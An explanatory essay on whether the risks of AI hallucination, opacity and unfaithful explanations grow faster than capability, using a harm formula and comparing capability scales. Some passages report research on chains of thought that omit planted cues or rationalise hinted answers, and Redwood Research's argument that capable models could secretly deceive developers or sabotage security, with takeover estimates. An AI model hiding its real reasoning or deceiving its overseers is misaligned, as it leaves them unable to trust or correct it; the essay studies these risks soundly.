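# Whether the Risks of Opacity and Hallucination in AI Grow Faster than Capability

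## What hallucination, opacity and weak explanations are

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions, summarise documents and write code, and people now use them in medicine, law and other work where mistakes can have serious consequences. They sometimes produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same confident tone as true ones. Nobody, including the companies that build the models, can fully explain how they produce a given output, a problem usually called opacity. When a model explains its answer, the explanation may not describe how it produced that answer. Some people expect the danger from these faults to grow faster than the models' capability, while others expect the faults to diminish as capability grows. They disagree partly because people use one word for several different failures.

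### How a language model writes

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far, and a simple procedure picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is finished. Developers train the model to compute these probabilities by having it predict each next token in an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions.

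OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and approximates their overall pattern. "Paris" becomes the likely continuation of "the capital of France is" because many people have written it, and no step in this process checks whether the sentence is true. The likely continuation is usually true when the fact is well documented. There is little pattern to learn for an obscure person's birthday, but the model can still produce a date.

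Further training leaves something in the model that resembles a check on hallucination. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism inside Claude that is active by default and leads it to reply that it doesn't have enough information to answer. A competing signal for familiar names switches this mechanism off, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer them about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the familiarity signal, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without interference when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, because familiarity is only a rough sign of having the facts. Tests that reward a guess over "I don't know" also push the model towards answering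 when it lacks the facts.

### Kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The simplest kind is a factual error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

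Other hallucinations concern sources, and court filings supply the clearest examples because legal arguments depend on their citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) classifies the errors that judges have found in real filings. In a Nevada case, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. That decision is real but does not address the rule. The paper also lists subtler errors: a real reference number attached to the name of a different case, a wrong page number, and a quotation that does not appear in the decision.

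A claim can be true even when the source cited for it does not support it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, gives the example of a tool stating correctly that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. If the tool cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, the answer is grounded, meaning that the source supports it. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is misgrounded, and the study counts it as a hallucination because the tool has falsely claimed support. If it cites nothing, the study calls the answer ungrounded and merely incomplete, since it asserts nothing false.

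These distinctions matter commercially. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its AI tool, a claim that could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the tool offered a real opinion by another judge. *Hallucination-Free?* rates such errors as potentially more dangerous than outright invention because they take more work to check. A search in a legal database quickly exposes an invented case, but to discover that a real case does not fit, someone has to read it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Even a source on the right subject may not be enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissenting opinion and a controlling statute cannot support the same kind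 of claim, and that jurisdiction and date also matter.

Researchers also divide hallucinations by what they contradict. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "faithfulness hallucination" for output that contradicts the supplied text and "factuality hallucination" for output that contradicts facts about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the first, in which a summary says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, although the supplied article says the agency approved it in 2019. The invented birthday is an example of the second. The term "faithfulness" is confusing here because people who study explanations use it to mean whether an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

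### Abstention and calibration

Some definitions of hallucination exclude wrong answers that express doubt. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) counts only statements "presented without qualifying language", though it includes unverified claims as well as false ones. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a narrower definition that covers only confident errors, meaning errors in responses that express no doubt, because these give the reader no cue to check them. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had made this distinction.

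Kim and colleagues also give "confabulation", elsewhere a synonym for hallucination, a narrower meaning. They put the same question to a model in many wordings. If some wording brings out the right answer, the information was accessible, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, missing that it was Noah. If every wording produces a confident error, they call it a confabulation. The test is useful, but its result depends on how many wordings the tester tries.

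A model abstains when it declines to answer or responds that it does not know. OpenAI gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The two models have similar accuracy but different error rates, and the size of that difference depends on the denominator. The error rates are 75% and 26% of all questions, but about 76% and 54% of the questions each model attempted. A "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. A low rate is also not enough to make a model good, since a model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate but would be useless.

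How sensibly a model abstains depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence each and about seventy are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration differs from accuracy, since this model is still wrong about thirty times. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a small model that has no knowledge of Māori and can simply reply "I don't know" to a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

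Kalai and colleagues argue that after initial training, the probabilities a model computes internally are reasonably well calibrated by one statistical measure. But a reader sees only the wording. If a model gives a hundred answers in equally firm sentences and thirty are wrong, the calibration doesn't help the reader find those thirty.

### Three kinds of opacity

People who call AI a "black box" usually mean that its internal computation is opaque. A model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and information is spread across them in a way that makes it hard to tell which part does what. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. For example, when Claude adds 36 and 59, its output, "95", does not show how it reached the answer. Using specialised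 tools, Anthropic's researchers found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and another that works out its last digit.

A model's written reasoning can also be opaque, even though anyone can read it. Many current models produce a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the answer. Bengio and colleagues print an example in which a model works on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, then ground, then drowned. The text lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possibilities and ends with a coffee bean. This text is itself output, generated token by token like the rest, so it is not a direct view of the model's computation.

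An experiment by Turpin and colleagues, described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), shows the difference. The experimenters planted a cue in the prompt, such as a suggestion that a wrong answer was correct. The cue influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not reflect it, so a reader could not have told why the answers had changed. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) stresses that monitorability is not the same as faithfulness, because a chain of thought can appear faithful and still omit the factor that mattered.

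Opacity also comes from what developers do not disclose. Companies usually limit what they publish about their training data, and they know things about safety problems and internal test results that outsiders do not. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of this secrecy protects intellectual property and security, but say it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A hospital that wants to know whether a model learned from an outdated treatment guideline may have no way to find out. A company could remove this kind of opacity by publishing documents, but the model's computation would be just as hard to understand even if the company published every parameter.

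### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

Some predictive systems are interpretable by design. A simple example is a hospital risk score that gives two points for age over 75, one for high blood pressure, and so on. Anyone can redo the sum, and the calculation explains the result. The score may be poor, but a person who doubts it can find the line that is wrong.

A large language model does not show how it reached an answer, so any explanation has to come from a separate process and is called a post-hoc explanation. One family of methods changes parts of the input, records how the output shifts, and ranks the parts by their apparent influence. A cruder method, almost certainly the most common among ordinary users, is to ask the model why it answered as it did. Other techniques try to explain the answer by examining the model's internal computation, but Bengio and colleagues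 caution that these techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

An explanation of this sort can be plausible without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a chain of thought as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually used. Plausibility is how convincing the steps are to a reader. When asked how it reached 95 in the addition problem, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the final digits and carrying the 1. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't match the parallel paths the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The sum was correct even though the explanation was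 unfaithful, so a right answer is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could find the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed in its written reasoning to have done a calculation of which they could find no trace. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to that answer.

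Few people have tools of that sort, so most tests of faithfulness are indirect. Lanham and colleagues, whose methods *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* summarises, altered the chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed. They had the model answer without any reasoning, or replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning may not have been needed to produce it. They also inserted mistakes, which should change the answer if the model relies on the steps, and reworded the steps, which should not. Failing such a test is informative, but passing is weaker evidence, because a chain of thought can leave something out even when the answer depends on it.

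### How the faults combine

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system what dose of a blood thinner to give an elderly patient whose kidneys work poorly. The system recommends the standard dose, states that the patient's kidney function requires no adjustment, and cites a guideline. The statement about the kidneys is false. The guideline exists, but its standard dose is for patients with healthy kidneys. The system also gives four tidy lines of reasoning that mention the patient's age, weight and kidney test.

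The doctor has few ways to catch this mistake. She cannot inspect the computation, so she cannot tell whether the kidney result affected the output. The written reasoning mentions the result, which is reassuring, but the mention may be like the carried 1, something a human explanation would contain. The developer has not published the model's training data, so she cannot find out whether an old guideline caused the mistake. The wording is as certain as it was in the correct recommendations she read earlier in the week. She would have to check the dosing table in the guideline, but the explanation has made that seem unnecessary. If she prescribes the dose, the mistake becomes an escaped error, one that passes whatever check people make before they use the output.

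The case is invented, but Bengio and colleagues list medical misdiagnoses among the documented harms of AI failures, and they single out users' tendency to trust confident-sounding outputs uncritically. Experiments are needed to determine how often an explanation makes a reader less careful and how often it helps. In this case, the outcome depends heavily on the faults occurring together. If the system had abstained, the doctor would have looked up the dose. If it had given the dose without reasons, she might well have done the same. If the recommendation had come from a simple points-based rule, she could have seen for herself whether the kidney result counted.

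## What it would mean for risk to grow faster than capability

The doctor's wrong dose is a single escaped error. The claim that risk grows faster than capability compares growth in the total harm from a great many such errors with growth in capability. Harm is fairly easy to define, but capability is harder because researchers measure it on scales that give enormously different estimates of how much it has grown.

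### Four factors in expected harm

Take one kind of use over a fixed period, such as dosing advice to hospital doctors during one year. The expected harm from the model's errors is

R = N × p × u × s

Here N is exposure, the number of uses in which an error could do harm; p is the error rate, the share of those uses in which the model makes an error; u is the share of errors that escape checking; and s is severity, the average harm from one escaped error. The formula is true by definition, because multiplying the first three factors gives the number of escaped errors, and multiplying that number by the average harm from each gives the total harm. People can therefore disagree only about the size of each factor.

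Exposure grows when more people use a model and when they give it more important work. A request for a birthday poem adds almost no exposure. Measuring exposure requires defining a single use, because an AI agent that takes two hundred steps to finish a job could count as one use or two hundred. Either definition works if the error rate is measured in the same unit.

The error rate should come from actual use, and a benchmark score is only a stand-in for it. If people bring harder questions to a better model, the error rate in practice will fall by less than the error rate on a fixed test.

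The share of errors that escape detection depends on the model, the checker and the kind of error. A misapplied citation, for example, is harder to catch than an invented one. Opacity is not a separate factor in the formula, but much of its effect would be to raise this share, as when the doctor could not tell whether the kidney result had been taken into account. Opacity may also keep the error rate high, because developers who cannot find the cause of an error will struggle to fix it.

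Severity needs a unit, such as money or extra days in hospital, and the unit has to be the same for both models being compared.

An expected total doesn't show how the harm is spread. If every hospital relies on the same model, one fault can affect all of them in the same week. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that expected losses in different domains can be added whether or not the losses are linked, but that links change the chance of several severe losses at once. They also object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal risk equation, because different routes to harm depend on different factors. The four-factor formula avoids much of this objection because it covers only one route, errors that people fail to catch, so it leaves out harm that users do with correct answers.

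### An invented example

Suppose a hospital group replaces an older model with a newer one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (N) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 times |
| Error rate (p) | 10% | 2% | one fifth |
| Share of errors that escape (u) | 20% | 60% | 3 times |
| Severity (s) | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| Total harm (R) | 20 | 120 | 6 times |
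| Harm per use (R ÷ N) | 0.020 | 0.024 | 1.2 times |

The older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 uses. Doctors catch 80 of them, and the remaining 20 do one unit of harm each. The newer model makes errors one-fifth as often, but the doctors use it five times as often, so it also makes 100 errors. The doctors catch only 40 of these, perhaps because they stayed alert when one answer in ten was wrong but stopped looking when it was one in fifty. The 60 they miss do two units of harm each because the hospital now trusts the model with riskier decisions.

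Measured by errors per use, the model has become five times safer, but harm per use has barely changed and total harm has risen sixfold. People who use different measures can therefore agree on the facts about this hospital and still disagree about whether AI is "getting more dangerous."

The factors may also influence each other. Fewer errors can lead people to check less, which raises u, and to delegate more, which raises N and s. The formula can't establish whether that happens, but it can be used to calculate how large the effect would have to be for harm per use to rise. With the newer model's error rate and severity, harm per use would have stayed at 0.020 if 50% of the errors had gone undetected instead of 60%.

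### What "faster" means

If capability doubles and harm doubles, the two have grown at the same rate. If capability doubles and harm quadruples, harm has grown faster. Economists express this kind of relationship as an elasticity. For harm R and capability C it is

elasticity = (change in ln R) ÷ (change in ln C)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into differences. An elasticity of 1 means that harm grows in proportion to capability. Above 1 it grows faster. Between 0 and 1 harm still grows, but more slowly than capability, and below 0 it shrinks as capability rises. In the case where capability doubles and harm quadruples, the elasticity is ln 4 ÷ ln 2, or 2.

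Taking logarithms also separates the sources of a rise in harm, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In the hospital example, exposure contributes +1.61, the error rate −1.61, escaped errors +1.10 and severity +0.69, for a total of 1.79, which is ln 6. The first two cancel, so the sixfold rise in harm is the threefold rise in escaped errors multiplied by the twofold rise in severity.

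This settles the top of the fraction. The bottom requires a number for capability.

### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Many models have been tested on more than one benchmark, and Epoch uses the overlaps to infer which benchmarks are harder. A model gets a higher value if it does better on harder benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even when the newer one gets nearly everything right on the tests that challenged the older one.

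Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves", but differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible unit: the time a task takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50% (METR also publishes an 80% horizon). A two-hour horizon therefore refers to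 the difficulty of the tasks, not to how long the agent works. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

In the simplest version of the curve, the logarithm of the odds of success equals α − β × log₂(t), where t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the agent's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are even when that expression is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). If every agent has the same β, adding a fixed amount to α always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

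This explains why the two measures look so different. Epoch's index resembles α, an ability score that progress raises by adding points. METR's horizon converts such a score into minutes, so adding points multiplies the horizon. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon.

### The same rise in harm on different scales

GPT-4 scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a ratio of 1.19. In the table that METR (2026) published in January, the 50% time horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 61. If the sixfold rise in harm from the hospital example had accompanied this change of models, the elasticity would be about 10 on Epoch's index and 0.44 on METR's time horizon. Harm would therefore be growing much faster than capability by the first measure and much more slowly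 by the second.

Shifting the zero of Epoch's index changes the result again. The models, the test results and the differences between scores all stay the same.

| Capability scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio | Elasticity if harm rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 125.8 | 150.0 | 1.19 | 10 |
| Epoch index minus 100 | 25.8 | 50.0 | 1.94 | 2.7 |
| Epoch index minus 121 | 4.8 | 29.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
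| METR horizon, minutes, older task set | 5.4 | 138 | 26 | 0.55 |
| METR horizon, minutes, January 2026 | 3.5 | 214 | 61 | 0.44 |

Temperature has the same problem. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50. An elasticity depends on ratios, and ratios aren't meaningful on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Moving the zero of Epoch's index could make the elasticity 10, 1 or almost any other positive value.

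One could instead drop ratios and calculate the rise in harm per index point. A sixfold rise over 24.2 points is about 7.7% per point, wherever the index's zero is set. But a point is not a natural unit of anything, so there is no reason to call 7.7% per point faster or slower than the growth in capability.

Comparing the index's growth in two periods works better, because the ratio of the two slopes doesn't depend on where the zero lies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Someone with good data on harm could check whether its growth had sped up by more than that. The answer could still depend on the measure of capability. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated by 90% on its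 own index in April 2024, but by only 40% on METR's horizon in October 2024. If growth in harm had accelerated by 60%, it would have sped up less than capability as measured by Epoch's index, but more than capability as measured by METR's horizon.

### Whether minutes settle it

METR's horizon is measured in time, which has a true zero, so the ratio of 61 is the same in minutes and in hours. The ratio also holds up reasonably well to changes in method. METR's older set of tasks gives a ratio of 26 and an elasticity of 0.55. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut those horizons by up to 20%, and a cut of that size for GPT-5 alone would move the elasticity from 0.44 to 0.46. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move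 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged.

The hypothetical rise in harm is slower than the rise in capability if a model with 61 times the time horizon is 61 times as capable, but that assumption is questionable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each one is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but it rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. More than half of the doublings in time horizon between GPT-4 and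 GPT-5 were between 2 and 30 minutes.

The ratio also depends on the kind of work. A METR post (2026) by one of the method's main authors notes that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The post adds that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate, because the remaining failures may be more complex and take more human labour to fix. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that horizons on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If capability grows more slowly, the same rise in harm gives a higher elasticity.

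METR has been changing what it measures. Its older tasks could not give reliable time horizons above 16 hours, and the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A scale built from such tasks would show much less progress than one built from coding problems. A claim that risk grows "faster than capability" is therefore incomplete without a named capability scale and a reason for preferring it.

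### Capability minus control

Some people compare capability with society's means of controlling it. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt them. If C_AI rises faster than C_control, the gap widens. That follows from the subtraction alone, and Sienicki and Sienicki say so themselves: the equations are "not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control".

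Subtracting control from capability requires measuring both in the same unit, and no such unit exists. Suppose an index of capability rises from 40 to 60 while an index of control rises from 50 to 65. Capability minus control has risen by 5. If someone reports the same control data in units half the size, control rises from 100 to 130, and the difference falls by 10. Sienicki and Sienicki note that rescaling both indices to run from 0 to 1 would not help, because sharing a range does not make unrelated quantities comparable.

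Even with a common unit, knowing whether the gap is widening would not show whether people are safe, because a widening gap can leave an adequate margin for some time and a constant gap can already be too wide. For practical purposes, Sienicki and Sienicki prefer a separate requirement for each kind of failure, since improvements elsewhere can hide a missing safeguard in a total score.

### Comparisons that do not need a capability scale

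The trend in harm per use, p × u × s, doesn't depend on how capability is measured. In the hospital example, harm per use rises from 0.020 to 0.024, a 20% increase whether severity is measured in dollars or euros. The comparison requires real counts of use and harm, which are harder to get than benchmark scores, and the uses have to be similar. If the newer model handles riskier patients, part of the rise in severity comes from the patients.

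Harm can also be measured relative to benefit, which is probably a fairer comparison when a model takes on more valuable work. Suppose each use of the older model saves a doctor 10 minutes and each use of the newer one saves 30. Harm per hour saved then falls from 0.12 to 0.048, even though harm per use has risen. It would rise if the newer model saved less than 12 minutes per use, reaching about 0.13 at 11 minutes. Harm and benefit can be in different units when checking whether their ratio rises or falls, but deciding whether the benefit outweighs the harm requires a common unit. That decision also raises a question of fairness, since the hospital saves the time while the patient suffers the wrong dose.

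A hospital can also test whether its safeguards are keeping up, one kind of error at a time. It could plant 100 known mistakes among each model's answers, in the style of that model's real ones, and count how many its doctors catch under normal working conditions. In the example, they would catch about 80 of the older model's mistakes and 40 of the newer model's. Whether 40 is enough depends on how much harm the hospital will accept. To keep harm per use at 0.020, its doctors would have to catch at least 50, so by that standard the safeguards have fallen behind. The hospital should count invented guidelines separately from real guidelines that the model has misapplied, because doctors may catch nearly all the invented ones and still miss most of the misapplied ones.

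## Three positions on whether the risks outrun capability

A hospital could plant mistakes and count how many its own doctors catch. People debating AI as a whole rarely have such counts, so they argue about whether exposure, errors, checking and severity will rise or fall as models improve. Some expect the risks to grow faster than capability, and others expect greater capability to reduce them. A third group treats reliability as a separate property, which may improve or stagnate while capability rises. One person can hold parts of more than one view. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that models are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them, and has also suggested that they may now hallucinate less than people do.

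### The risks outrun capability

A model has to be good enough to use before its mistakes can hurt anyone. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini (2025), who was a security researcher at Google in 2019, recalls going to an OpenAI dinner that year about the dangers of GPT-2, an early language model, to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was right about GPT-2, but only because it was too incompetent to harm anyone, so he could not infer anything about its successors from that argument. In terms of the formula, GPT-2 had a very high error rate but almost no exposure, so the total harm was close to zero.

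A better model changes every factor. People use it for more tasks, which raises exposure, and let it do more without approval, which raises severity. It makes fewer errors, but the obvious ones disappear first, so those that remain are harder to spot. A further assumption, which experiments can test, is that people who rarely find errors stop looking for them. Subtler errors and less careful checking both raise the share of errors that go unnoticed. Total harm rises if these increases outweigh the fall in the error rate.

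The fullest account of the growth in authority is Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post about AI systems that work against their developers. Companies currently limit what their models can do, and people check the outputs, especially where mistakes would be serious. But Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, expects companies to run powerful models autonomously and on a massive scale because this will be very productive.

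The post gives two more reasons for risk to rise. Models that are better at opaque reasoning, which does not appear in any text people can read, are more likely to start deceiving their developers without anyone noticing. A more capable model can also do more damage if it turns against its developers, for example by slowly sabotaging computer security. Both reasons concern sabotage, but the point about authority also applies to honest mistakes, because a wrong dose that nobody reviews harms the patient whatever caused it.

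Redwood Research roughly estimates that, if a developer makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment, systems that triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over the world. Its guess is 5% for systems that speed up research tenfold and 25% for systems just able to automate it fully. Going from a threefold to a tenfold speed-up multiplies capability by 3.3 and risk by 20, an elasticity of about 2.5. Counting only the speed that AI adds (two and nine times the original pace) lowers the elasticity to 2.0. Redwood calls its numbers very uncertain, so the calculation shows how strongly it believes that risk outruns capability but is not evidence for that belief. Redwood also acknowledges that the risk would be substantially lower if models kept a chain of thought that people can read.

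In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei worries mainly about opacity and describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model. In one medium-sized model, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features, which are internal patterns that correspond to concepts people can recognise. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the researchers may have found about 3% of them, and larger models are more complicated still.

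In his April 2025 essay, Amodei was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. These forecasts can be compared directly because both are in years, whereas capability and control have no common unit. People can still disagree about when a model counts as a country of geniuses or when a diagnosis counts as reliable.

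A much older statement of the view is based on a list of accidents. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016, ten of them from the last two years of that period, and describes the trend as exponential. It includes only the first failure of each kind and leaves out hacking and other deliberate causes. The entries include both a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and a single game lost by a Go program of world-champion standard. The list doesn't account for how much AI was used. Far more people used AI in 2016 than in 1982, and journalists wrote about it more, so the list could have grown even if failures per use had fallen.

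Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that AI failures would increase in frequency and severity "proportionate to AIs' capability". This wording is probably too loose to give an elasticity. If it means that total harm grows in proportion to capability, the elasticity is 1. If it means that frequency and severity each double when capability doubles, total harm, which is their product, quadruples and the elasticity is 2. They were clearer about the effects of general AI. They compared failures of narrow systems to computer security breaches, which are unpleasant but usually tolerable, whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance to recover.

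Carlini expects much of the damage to come from many small harms. Companies will use models for jobs they can't do well because models are cheap and can run around the clock. A model will also attempt an impossible task, whereas a person would usually object. He finds it plausible that such errors could do a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. For 300 million people, that is about three dollars each, too little for anyone to report as an AI failure. Some individual harms are larger. Carlini notes that landlords already use models to screen tenants, and that an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects has no way to learn why.

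The formula limits this argument, because the share of errors that escape cannot exceed 100%. If people miss 20% of an older model's errors and then stop checking altogether, the share that escapes rises only fivefold. If the error rate meanwhile falls a hundredfold, harm per use can rise only if severity increases more than twentyfold. Careless checking can therefore cancel out one large improvement in accuracy, but not a long series of them. In the long run, the argument depends on people giving models ever more work, or ever more dangerous work.

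The risks may not grow faster than capability. Amodei himself reports that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can set firm limits on its errors. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, opacity can rule AI out entirely. Opacity makes errors harder to catch, but it also limits exposure to them and their severity. Progress in interpretability could remove that limit, and people might then use models they understand better for riskier work.

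This view already assumes that error rates fall, so a falling error rate is not evidence against it. It would be stronger evidence if harm per use fell over several generations of models doing the same kind of work, while people gave the models more authority. If a hospital's doctors caught as large a share of each new model's typical mistakes as they had of the previous model's, the step about checking would fail at that hospital, and the argument would have to rely on exposure and severity.

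### Capability reduces the risks

The opposite case is that more capable models help reduce these risks. They have learned more facts, so they have fewer gaps to fill with guesses, and they may be better at detecting the gaps that remain. They can also search for information or run a calculation, which lowers the error rate further. People can use them to check other models, which lowers the share of errors that go undetected.

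The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes how OpenAI hopes to combine these methods. A model would use calculators, databases and retrieved documents, and separate components would fact-check its output. If the model was still unsure, it would ask for help or stop. OpenAI thinks language models will always produce some hallucinations, even with these measures.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made a bolder claim in February 2026, when he told the television channel CNBC, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." He had been cautious in November 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports that he expected a solution to require more computing power and said that people could not yet fully trust even the best answers.

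The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* calls Huang's claim untrue, though it allows that he may have meant that models now hallucinate too rarely for most people to notice. It also notes that Nvidia profits when customers believe more computing brings more revenue. That is a reason for caution, but the more direct problem is that a single hallucination disproves the claim as worded.

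Unless a model's error rate is exactly zero, wider use produces more errors, even if errors are rare. A person who meets one hallucination in 10,000 answers might never notice it, but at that rate a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce 100,000 hallucinations daily.

Huang wants exposure to grow. Fortune (2025) reports that he told Nvidia's staff he wanted AI to automate every task it could, and that where it did not yet work they should "use it until it does" and help improve it. This means using models where their error rate is still high, although Nvidia's engineers are better placed than most people to notice the mistakes. In July 2026 he warned policymakers that "science fiction" fears could slow AI adoption, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Someone who considers slow adoption harmful would naturally measure AI's harm relative to its benefit.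 By that measure, AI can become safer even while total harm rises, as it did in the hospital example when each use saved more of the doctor's time.

Amodei made a more modest claim about accuracy in May 2025, a month after his essay on interpretability. He suggested at two events that models may hallucinate less often than humans, at least in well-defined factual settings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025). This doesn't contradict the essay, since a model can be accurate and still be impossible to understand.

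Comparing a model with a person is sensible when an employer is choosing between them, but it doesn't show whether risk is rising or falling from one model to the next. A model and a person with the same error rate may also do different amounts of harm. Carlini's comparison suggests that a person's errors may be easier to prevent, because someone whose job is too hard will usually admit it and then learn. Doctors are also likely to make different mistakes from one another, whereas hospitals that use the same model are all exposed to its faults.

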